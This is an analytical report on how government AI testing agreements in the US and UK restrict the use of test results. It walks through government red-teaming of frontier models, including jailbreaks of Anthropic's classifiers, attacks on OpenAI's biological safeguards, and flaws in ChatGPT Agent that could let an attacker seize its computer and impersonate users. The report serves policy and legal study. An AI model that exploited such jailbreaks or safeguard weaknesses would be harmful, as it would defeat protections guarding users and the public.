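# Use restrictions in government AI testing agreements with frontier developers

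## What government testing agreements are and what a test produces

Under a government testing agreement, a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, lets a government body evaluate those models. The testing body is part of the Commerce Department in the United States and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the United Kingdom. The companies take part voluntarily. They often give the testers access to a model before its release, and sometimes they supply a version with its safeguards reduced or turned off. The government therefore holds material that the companies would not publish and that other people could misuse. Neither government has published the terms on which it tests.

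### The two institutes

The US institute started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its first job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines and to address the risks of advanced AI.

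On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition in AI, and to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. This widened the use of test results, because a score that helps to show whether a model is dangerous can also help to show how far an American company is ahead of its foreign rivals.

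The agency got its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. By 12 October, news reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission barely changed, and the tasks on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The testing agreements don't have to be reopened to adopt the new term, because the order exempts existing contracts and other historical documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald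 Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

It is less clear who runs the institute now. Formally, it remains a Commerce Department unit. But CNA, citing the news site The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cited two former officials who said the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. The AP story also put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and noted that the institute had no permanent leader.

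The British counterpart, UK AISI, was also founded in 2023. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) described its original remit as security risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a very capable system, plus some work on social harms like misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, dropped the work on bias, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that security had been the focus from the start.

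### The agreements by date

Several of the documents below are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which record what the parties intend to do and are usually not legally binding.

- **August 2024.** The US AI Safety Institute announced MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI on the 29th.
- **February 2025.** The UK government signed a general memorandum with Anthropic, largely about the use of AI in public services.
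- **July 2025.** The UK government signed a general memorandum with OpenAI.
- **December 2025.** The UK government did the same with Google DeepMind.
- **May 2026.** CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the 5th. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, without giving a date.

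The list leaves out the arrangements under which UK AISI actually tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged having an agreement with UK AISI, but neither dated it in the September 2025 posts discussed below. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that UK AISI and its US counterpart tested o1 together before its release on 5 December 2024, seven months before the UK signed its general memorandum with OpenAI. Some other understanding, written or not, must have covered that test.

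### What a developer hands over

At a minimum, testers can use the model much as customers do, but earlier. CAISI, for example, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used the time to learn how the system was built.

A commercial model will normally refuse to help with a weapon. A refusal shows a tester with ordinary access that the safeguard held, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Developers therefore supply versions that refuse less or not at all. One common type is the "helpful-only" model, which tries to answer whatever the user asks. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

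Developers also give testers material other than models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that, for one round of work, the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguard systems, helpful-only models, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off the enforcement system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar list but adds a record of vulnerabilities the company already knew about. Anthropic also let the testers directly see the scores that its filters assigned to their attempts.

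So the institutes receive a good deal of sensitive information before anyone runs a test. To cover all the sensitive information involved, a rule would have to include both the company's documents, such as design documents, and what the testers work out for themselves.

### What comes back

The simplest product of a test is a capability score, which shows how well the model did on a set of tasks, usually compared with earlier models. A score is of little use to an attacker, but it may be very valuable to a competitor or an investor if the model has not been released. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST noted that some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

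Each score is based on transcripts, the full record of what the testers typed and what the model answered. Transcripts can be more hazardous than the score because they contain the answers themselves. If a helpful-only model competently answers a question about a pathogen, anyone with the transcript can read that answer, while the score shows only that the model succeeded.

The institutes may also write a report. For o1 they published an overview, with findings for each area tested, and a longer technical paper. Publication by the American institute has since become less certain. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times in June 2026, cited unnamed people who said that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing its model assessments while the White House put a new executive order into effect.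 The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, which is a slight overstatement. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and NIST's news list includes a guidance paper under the CAISSI name. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anybody can download, so CAISI needed no agreement to test it. A halt matters more for tests of unreleased American models, because outsiders cannot repeat them.

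A test can also reveal a weakness in the model's safeguards, usually called a "jailbreak", that lets someone get the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. A "universal" jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, which makes it much more valuable to both the company and an attacker.

Finally, the model under test may find flaws in third-party software. Anthropic's Mythos made this a practical concern in 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it only to a group of American firms because it was so good at identifying critical software vulnerabilities. Testers who run such a model on real programs rather than practice targets could learn of vulnerabilities in products whose makers don't know about the test.

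### The safeguard tests of 2025

The fullest public account of what such testing yields comes from the two companies' posts, both dated 12 September 2025.

According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

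In the other, slower piece of work, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models for biological harm. This began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its filters. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

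Anthropic gave both institutes several successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to test on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These classifiers are filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic patched some of them individually. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the safeguard because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped related ones.

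These are the companies' own accounts, and a company chooses which of its weaknesses to describe. Anthropic gave no count of the vulnerabilities and no success rates. The institutes' announcements did not supply the missing details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) covers CAISI's work in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the company posts for details, and UK AISI did much the same. The testers also had inside information and worked with account bans suspended, advantages that OpenAI pointed out real attackers would lack. A successful attack in these conditions therefore shows what somebody could do with the testers' notes, but not that an outsider could have managed it.

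### Keeping a secret and not using it

A promise to keep information secret doesn't limit how the person who made it can use that information. Suppose a locksmith promises a homeowner to tell nobody what he finds, then discovers that the back door opens if you lift the handle and push. He could let himself in while the family is away without breaking his promise. To rule that out, the owner needs a second promise that he will use the discovery only to repair the door.

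The first promise is a confidentiality term, which limits whom the recipient of information may tell. The second is a use restriction, which limits what the recipient may do with it. Either can exist without the other. If the locksmith had described the fault to a colleague to get advice on the repair, he would have broken the first promise but kept the second.

With most business secrets, the gap between restricting disclosure and restricting use is tolerable, because the main danger is that the secret reaches a competitor. Test results are different because the recipient is a government, which may have its own uses for them. A description of a jailbreak detailed enough for an engineer to fix it is usually detailed enough for someone else to use it. A confidentiality term would stop an institute from publishing that description, but would not by itself stop a government team with permission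 to read it from trying the technique on the live product. The institutes also acknowledge purposes other than repair. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two aims for the institute's work, to help developers strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The second aim requires someone in government to learn from the results, but does not specify who that is or what they do next.

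Some test results keep their value longer than others. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day, and a use restriction would have had little left to protect afterwards. But Anthropic was still using one recent universal jailbreak to improve its defenses when it published its post. A flaw that a model discovers in other software stays open until the maker of that software learns of it and repairs it. That maker is not a party to the testing agreement and may not know the agreement exists. The ChatGPT Agent flaws also show a problem with any rule that protects only findings marked as dangerous, because on CAISI's first reading nobody would have marked them.

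## What is known of the US agreements

None of the US agreements is public, so nobody outside the government and five companies can check whether they contain a use restriction. The evidence consists of two press releases, a few remarks by spokespeople, and the policy instructions the institute was following when it renegotiated its first two agreements.

### The memoranda of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. In its announcement, NIST wrote that each one set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, so testing could continue while customers were using them. The memoranda also provided for joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. NIST did not define a major model in the announcement or say how long before release the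 institute would receive one.

NIST worded the part about feedback more loosely, writing that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. This states an intention, which may or may not rest on a clause in the memoranda. It is unclear whether the companies had a right to hear what the testers found, or whether the memoranda allowed the institute to discuss its findings with UK AISI.

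In practice, the US and UK institutes worked together, including on a joint test of o1. UK AISI had shared results with the US institute even before the US memoranda existed. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results under an agreement between the two governments' testers.

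From the start, NIST expected the evaluations to advance its own work on AI as well as help the companies fix their models. This is a reason to doubt that the memoranda limited NIST to helping with fixes.

A NIST spokesperson said the agency wasn't sharing the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. That would be a good reason to withhold a release schedule or a description of an unreleased model, but it is harder to see what a competitor would gain from a clause on how long the institute keeps transcripts, or one that forbids the government to try a jailbreak on the live product. Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI had negotiated different terms, and neither wanted the other to learn what it had conceded. But NIST could have redacted the sensitive passages and published the rest, and the spokesperson's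 reported answer doesn't explain why it didn't.

### The announcement of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* is the fullest official description of the current agreements. It consists of four paragraphs and a quotation from Chris Fall, the institute's director at the time.

NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said CAISI would evaluate models before deployment and conduct "targeted research" to assess what frontier models can do and to advance AI security. The announcement doesn't use the word "safety", which appeared throughout the 2024 announcement.

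NIST wrote that the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships", which "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say who asked for the renegotiation or what changed. The 2024 memoranda are therefore out of date. Even if they leaked, readers would have to guess which of the terms agreed under the Biden administration still apply.

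NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. NIST does not claim that CAISI is the only contact, so the description does not imply that other agencies have to go through it.

The agreements allow evaluation before a model is publicly released, assessment after deployment, and other research. NIST counted 40-odd evaluations but did not break them down by company or say how many had led to a published report. Some of the models were still unreleased, so the institute holds results about products that their makers may never sell.

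Fall's quotation has nothing on terms. The sentence after it has the most to do with use:

- The agreements "support information-sharing". NIST did not specify who shares what with whom.
- They drive "voluntary product improvements". A developer can therefore hear about a weakness and decide not to fix it.
- They help to ensure "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and of international AI competition. The wording is "in government", which is a good deal wider than "in CAISI".

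In the next sentence, NIST describes a practice involving models with reduced or removed safeguards, but doesn't state whether the agreements require a company to supply such a model, or whether a company that does can attach conditions. NIST adds that evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

The agreements support testing in classified environments, which could let testers use secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hacking to design harder tests. It could also leave the company with less information, because employees without a security clearance can't read a classified finding, even one about their own product. It is unknown whether or how the agreements deal with this. NIST wrote that the drafters had left the flexibility needed to respond quickly to advances in AI. This might mean that the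 wording is broad enough to cover models nobody has built yet. It might also mean that the parties can change the terms of a test without reopening the whole agreement, in which case even the full text wouldn't show which rules applied to a particular model.

The companies' comments add little about use restrictions. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft described the aims as assessing safeguards and helping to reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks", but these aims do not set limits on use.

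The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about why. NIST's copy contains the full text, and nothing suggests that the agreements had lapsed.

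### What the renegotiation had to reflect

NIST tied the new terms to the commerce secretary's directives, so those directives are the best available clue to what changed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement, Howard Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and "evaluators", meaning outside organizations that test models. He told it to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The 2026 agreements go further by also supporting classified testing. Another agency may lead the classified part, since Lutnick also told CAISI to conduct evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

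CAISI was also to collaborate with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy in its suit for records about federal AI oversight, BIS issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. The complaint does not connect the directive to any CAISI test, but a developer whose test results might reach BIS now has a concrete reason to care what BIS may do with them.

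The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it directs CAISI to lead assessments of models for national security and to form part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem". It also instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. If that covers CAISI's evaluations, a regulator could use a test that a company volunteered for as evidence in a case against that company. The instruction is only to explore the idea, though, and doesn't single out CAISI's tests.

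The public record does not show how much the renegotiation loosened the terms of the 2024 memoranda. If the memoranda confined the institute to safety research, CAISI could not have used a score to judge how far American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, and the new terms would have had to remove that limit. If there was no such limit, the renegotiation may have done little more than update the institute's name and delete references to Biden's executive order. In either case, the current agreements almost certainly allow the comparison with foreign rivals, because NIST lists an understanding of international competition among the things they support. They could still forbid a government hacking team from using a jailbreak.

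Anthropic had particular reason to care about such limits when it renegotiated. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore giving early access to an institute whose directives require it to work with the Pentagon, while two lawsuits between the company and the Pentagon were still open in May. It is not known whether Anthropic asked for or got extra protection.

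### Their legal form

The government could have written these agreements as cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside party under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. NIST uses a CRADA for its AI research consortium. No official appears to have said publicly whether any of the five testing agreements is one.

The best evidence of the agreements' legal form comes from Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), which quotes a spokesperson saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". This suggests that those two are not cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), though a memorandum of understanding can still contain binding terms. The form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is even less clear, because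 NIST called them simply "agreements".

None of the five texts appears to have become public through a freedom-of-information release, a court case or Congress. A lawsuit over secret federal rules for testing AI concerns a different document.

### The White House framework of August 2026

That document resulted from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models". These are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through a classified process, and the NSA's director decides which ones qualify. NIST is only consulted.

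Under section 3(b)(ii) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government's access is to be subject to appropriate "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The passage lists use and nondisclosure separately, so it does not treat nondisclosure requirements as covering use.

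Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists use as a separate protection. A commentary on Mondaq omits use from its list, and adds that the specifics of the protections would depend on how agencies implemented the order.

This passage concerns access to models and doesn't mention test results, so a requirement could bar officials from using the model for other work and still leave the transcripts unprotected. The word "appropriate" leaves the substance of the requirement to the framework. The order governs the framework, not CAISI's agreements, so it shows that the government was willing to accept some kind of use requirement in June 2026, but not that it had accepted one in May.

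On 3 August an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified but said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement and that, according to one source, only a handful were present when the framework itself was discussed.

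Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed sources in the press. As Nolan described it:

- The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. Her source said that it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close as possible to the one they intend to launch.
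- A mix of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, and the people running that environment log access in detail.

She also cited an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and took "employees" to mean the developer's staff. The word could just as well mean government employees, which would fit the order's requirement on insider risk.

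The access logs would help to enforce a use restriction, because an investigator could find out who had opened the model and when. They would help less with restrictions on test results, because they don't record what an official does with a description of a working jailbreak after reading it.

The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished more than a month later. The columnist in Semafor's *View* was fairly relaxed about this because he thinks the real value of early access is a head start for the government, including in offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute was worried by much the same possibility. She said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if governments were using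 harmful capabilities found in these models, "we wouldn't know". Both commented without having seen the framework, and neither offered evidence that the government had used test results in this way.

Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text of the agreements on 7 August. El-Mallawany (2026) told the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that three weeks later the Treasury and BIS had not acknowledged the request, and the White House science office had asked her to paste it into the body of an email because it couldn't accept attachments. The group sued on 1 September.

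The government replied on 30 October. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a post on a little-known website that links to the government's letter, reports that the four bodies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government.

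Exemption 1 is surprising because an official had reportedly called the framework unclassified in August. Parts of the document may be classified, or the official may have been imprecise. Exemption 5 is also disputable, since Protect Democracy alleges that the administration had already shared the framework with selected companies. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information and most closely matches the explanation NIST gave in 2024.

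Even if Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, the CAISI agreements will probably stay secret. Its requests cover the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. NIST is not a defendant. It is also unclear how the framework relates to the agreements. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that CAISI's voluntary testing and any new White House review would probably run in parallel, but that it was unclear how they might interact. A model that goes through both might be subject to two sets of rules on use, or the newer set might replace the older.

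### The terms, one by one

A press release leaves out most of what is in any agreement. NIST did not mention deletion in May 2026, for example, but that is no evidence that the agreements lack a deletion clause. In the table, "nothing" means the government has said nothing publicly on that point about the CAISI agreements. The "implied" column contains inferences, some of them weak.

| Term | Stated | Implied | Unknown |
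|---|---|---|---|
| Use | NIST lists voluntary product improvements and government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. | The government may use results to compare American and foreign models. | Whether any clause limits use, for example by forbidding an agency to exploit a jailbreak or a software flaw. |
| Sharing | The agreements "support information-sharing", and evaluators from other agencies may take part. | Some results reach people outside the institute. | Which agencies receive which results, and whether the developer has to consent. |
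| Retention | Nothing. | The institute probably keeps scores, because it compares new models with older ones. | How long it keeps transcripts and reports, and whether it must return or delete them. |
| Publication | Nothing on who decides. | The institute can publish some findings, as it did for OpenAI's o1. | Whether a developer can review, delay or veto a report. |
| Termination | Nothing. | A developer can probably stop supplying new models, because participation is voluntary. | Notice periods, and what happens to material the institute already holds. |
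| Remedy | Nothing. | Nothing reliable. | Whether a developer can do anything if an agency breaks the terms. |

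## What NIST's published research contract says

NIST has not published its agreements with the frontier developers, but it has published other contracts under which outside organizations give it AI systems and data to study. The closest to a testing agreement is a December 2023 template that NIST wrote for its AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a Federal Register notice, announced the consortium in November 2023. Its members were to help NIST work out how to measure AI systems. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), more than 600 organizations sent letters of interest, and those NIST selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or, if they legally could not, use an alternative. More than 280 organizations took part.

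The template's national security clause shows that it was not meant for testing unreleased frontier models, but an example of such a test makes the other clauses easier to follow. Suppose a developer signs the contract and gives NIST a model with its safeguards removed, plus a confidential description of the filters on its commercial product. Government testers then find a jailbreak that gets past those filters. The contract treats the model, the description and the jailbreak differently.

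### What the company supplies

The model is a contribution, and clause 5.2 gives it the strongest protection in the contract. NIST may use a member's contributions only for the consortium's purpose, and they go back to the member at the end. Under this use restriction, NIST would be in breach if an official used the model to write malware for an intelligence operation, even if nobody outside the government found out.

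NIST has a nearly identical clause in the CRADA for consortia at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations of security products. The agreement lists materials, equipment, software and cloud services as possible contributions. The company keeps ownership and pays for the return. A duty to return contributions works well for a server but less well for a file, because NIST could send the file back and still have a copy, and the clause contains no separate duty to delete. If the company only gave NIST access to a model on the company's own computers, there is nothing to return, and the company can close the account.

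The description of the filters is proprietary information, a category that covers trade secrets and other confidential scientific or business material. Clause 4.1 restricts whom NIST may give it to, with an exemption for "the Federal Government", which article 2.2 defines as the federal agencies that are members of the consortium. The exemption therefore doesn't cover agencies that haven't joined.

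That is a sensible limit, although a company can't know when it signs which agencies will join later. This might matter in the case of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, one of the consortium's task groups will work with IARPA to make large language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST doesn't say whether IARPA has joined as a member or is only helping from outside. Under the 2023 definition, the exemption would cover IARPA only if it is a member.

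Clause 4.1 also lacks a promise that NIST makes in its standard contract for research with a single company. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) limits the agency's use of a company's proprietary information to the purposes set out in the project's research plan. The consortium's clause restricts only disclosure. The drafters may have thought that clause 5.2 already limited use, and perhaps it does if the company lists its document among its contributions. A company that hands over the document informally, halfway through a project, would be in a weaker position.

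The company probably couldn't fill the gap with its own terms of service, because under clause 7.1 the CRADA displaces the company's license terms. In the cybersecurity center's version, NIST specifies that this covers end-user license agreements, "shrink wrap" licenses and any other terms that come with the product, including ones the company introduces later. The clause prevents a government researcher from accidentally changing a federal contract by clicking "I agree" to install software. It also frees testers from terms that forbid them to attack a model's safeguards, which would make their work difficult. But the clause displaces helpful restrictions too. If a company's standard license bars customers from using its product for surveillance, for example, NIST isn't bound by that when it uses the contributed copy, so any limit has to be in the CRADA itself.

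### What the testers find

The jailbreak is a research result. Clause 4.4 lets both NIST and the company use and disclose research results, and it does not expressly limit that use to the consortium's purpose. NIST may use what a company contributes only for a stated purpose, but neither side has made a similar promise about the results.

The difference would matter if another agency wanted to try the jailbreak on the live product. Its officials could open an ordinary account and type in what the testers had typed, without using the model that the company gave NIST, which is what clause 5.2 protects. They might well break the account's terms of service, but every customer accepts those terms, and the contract with NIST would give the company no additional protection.

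NIST's usual definition of proprietary information makes it difficult for the company to claim a working jailbreak as its own, even though the jailbreak reveals how its filters work. In both the two-party template and the cybersecurity center's, proprietary information is material that the company provides to NIST and has developed "exclusively at private expense". It can include data created during the project, but only if the company alone created it at its own facilities. A jailbreak that government employees find on government time meets none of these conditions. The company has a better case for the parts of a test report that repeat its description of the filters, because that description is still its information even if someone else wrote the report. Clause 4.1 could therefore protect one page of a report but leave both sides free to use another as they like.

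NIST's drafters put a purpose limit in clause 5.2 but not in clause 4.4, and a reader would naturally take the omission as deliberate. This weakens another reasonable reply, that everything done under a contract should serve the contract's purpose whether or not each clause repeats it.

The omission has an innocent explanation. In its old FAQ, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and members joined to develop measurement methods that everybody could use. A purpose limit on a better way to score chatbots would defeat the point of the project. Companies, too, can use the results to improve their products without asking permission. The omission becomes a problem only if somebody applies the same wording to a result that is dangerous to use, such as a jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw.

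Clause 4.5 gives the other side 30 days to review results before they are published. In the two-party template, which has the same review period, NIST explains that the review is meant to prevent anyone from inadvertently publishing proprietary information or an invention that still needs a patent application. On that wording, the company can object to particular passages but has no general right to stop the paper. The listed grounds also don't include danger. If the model produced a recipe for a toxin that was neither patentable nor proprietary, the company would have to rely on NIST's good sense to keep it out. The review applies only to public disclosure, so it wouldn't cover an official emailing the jailbreak to a colleague at another agency.

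### The same split in other NIST contracts

The terms of one template might be an accident of drafting. NIST has published at least three other relevant templates, including the data transfer agreement for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program in which volunteers and experts talk to companies' chatbots while NIST records the conversations. The table shows what NIST may do under each.

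| Contract | With what the company supplies | With what the work produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI consortium CRADA, 2023 | Use contributions only for the consortium's purpose. | Use and disclose results, with no express purpose limit. |
| Two-party CRADA, 2018 | Use proprietary information only for the purposes in the research plan. | Use data "for their own purposes", a right that both parties have, consistent with their other obligations. |
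| Cybersecurity center CRADA | Use contributions only for the consortium's purpose. The parties exchange no proprietary information at all. | Publish a practical guide. Inventions go into the public domain. |
| ARIA data transfer agreement | Use the company's software and access credentials only for the named research. | Publish anonymized results at NIST's discretion, and share them with other companies in the program. |

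The two-party template has the most direct wording on results. "Their own purposes" could cover almost anything NIST does. The words "consistent with their obligations" keep the confidentiality clause in force, so NIST couldn't publish a trade secret by calling it data, but they don't add a limit on purpose that the contract otherwise lacks. The limit on using a company's secrets and the freedom to use the data both continue after the contract ends, because NIST lists the articles on proprietary information and intellectual property among those that survive termination.

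How much the limit restricts NIST depends on the research plan, which the parties write for each project. A plan to "test and strengthen the biological safeguards of model X" would confine NIST to that job, while a plan to "improve the government's understanding of frontier AI" would allow nearly any analysis an agency might want to do. Under the template's instructions, the plan has to state how NIST will benefit and how the project fits its mission, which pushes the drafters to think about the government's interests. A company negotiating such a contract should therefore spend at least as much time on the research plan as on the confidentiality clause.

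ARIA comes closer to frontier testing in its procedures, though not in its subject matter. The chatbots help with meal planning or avoid giving away the plots of television programs. But the company keeps the model on its own servers and gives NIST access to it, as a developer might before a launch, and the work includes attempts to break the model's safeguards. In NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, the agency promises to delete the company's software and credentials within 60 days of the end of the project, except for one copy kept to show compliance. It makes no such promise about the conversations. The chatbot's replies count as "non-proprietary" from the start, and NIST may keep using those it already has if the company withdraws.

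In the ARIA contract, but not in the CRADAs, NIST also writes several times that it will not test a company's system for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". This shows that NIST is willing to put a statement about government purposes into a contract for AI testing. The statement would reassure a company worried about handing evidence to a regulator, but it only describes why NIST runs the tests. It does not forbid a regulator to read the published results and draw its own conclusions. None of the four contracts includes a firmer clause that would bar all agencies from using the results in an enforcement case.

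### Leaving the contract, and suing over it

Clause 6.2 of the consortium template lets either side leave on 30 days' notice. NIST uses the same period in the other three contracts, so this is almost certainly a standard term. A company can leave to stop supplying new material, but this does little to prevent misuse, because an agency that already has a description of a jailbreak can use it without the company's further cooperation. Leaving can even hurt the company, because it loses regular contact with the testers, which is its best chance of hearing what they have found.

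Clause 7.8 rules out claims for lost profits and consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach), which are the losses a developer would be most likely to suffer. If an official leaked the jailbreak and strangers started using it, the company might take its model offline for a week to rebuild the filters. The lost subscriptions would be lost profits. If a large customer canceled because it no longer trusted the product, that would probably be a consequential loss. The engineers' wages for the week might still count as a direct loss, but they would be a small part of the total. The exclusion protects the company as well as NIST, and companies often accept similar terms from each other, but the risks here are uneven because NIST has no profits to lose.

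The cybersecurity center's contract contains almost the same exclusion, but the two-party template does not, so NIST doesn't include it in every contract. The template instead refers disputes back to the people who signed the agreement. If they can't settle the matter, either party may terminate the agreement immediately.

### The national security exception

Clause 4.6 excludes the testing most relevant to this report. Any NIST testing of specific models for national security will take place under "a separate agreement". The consortium's members could work together on how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, but the template would not govern a test of whether one company's new model does.

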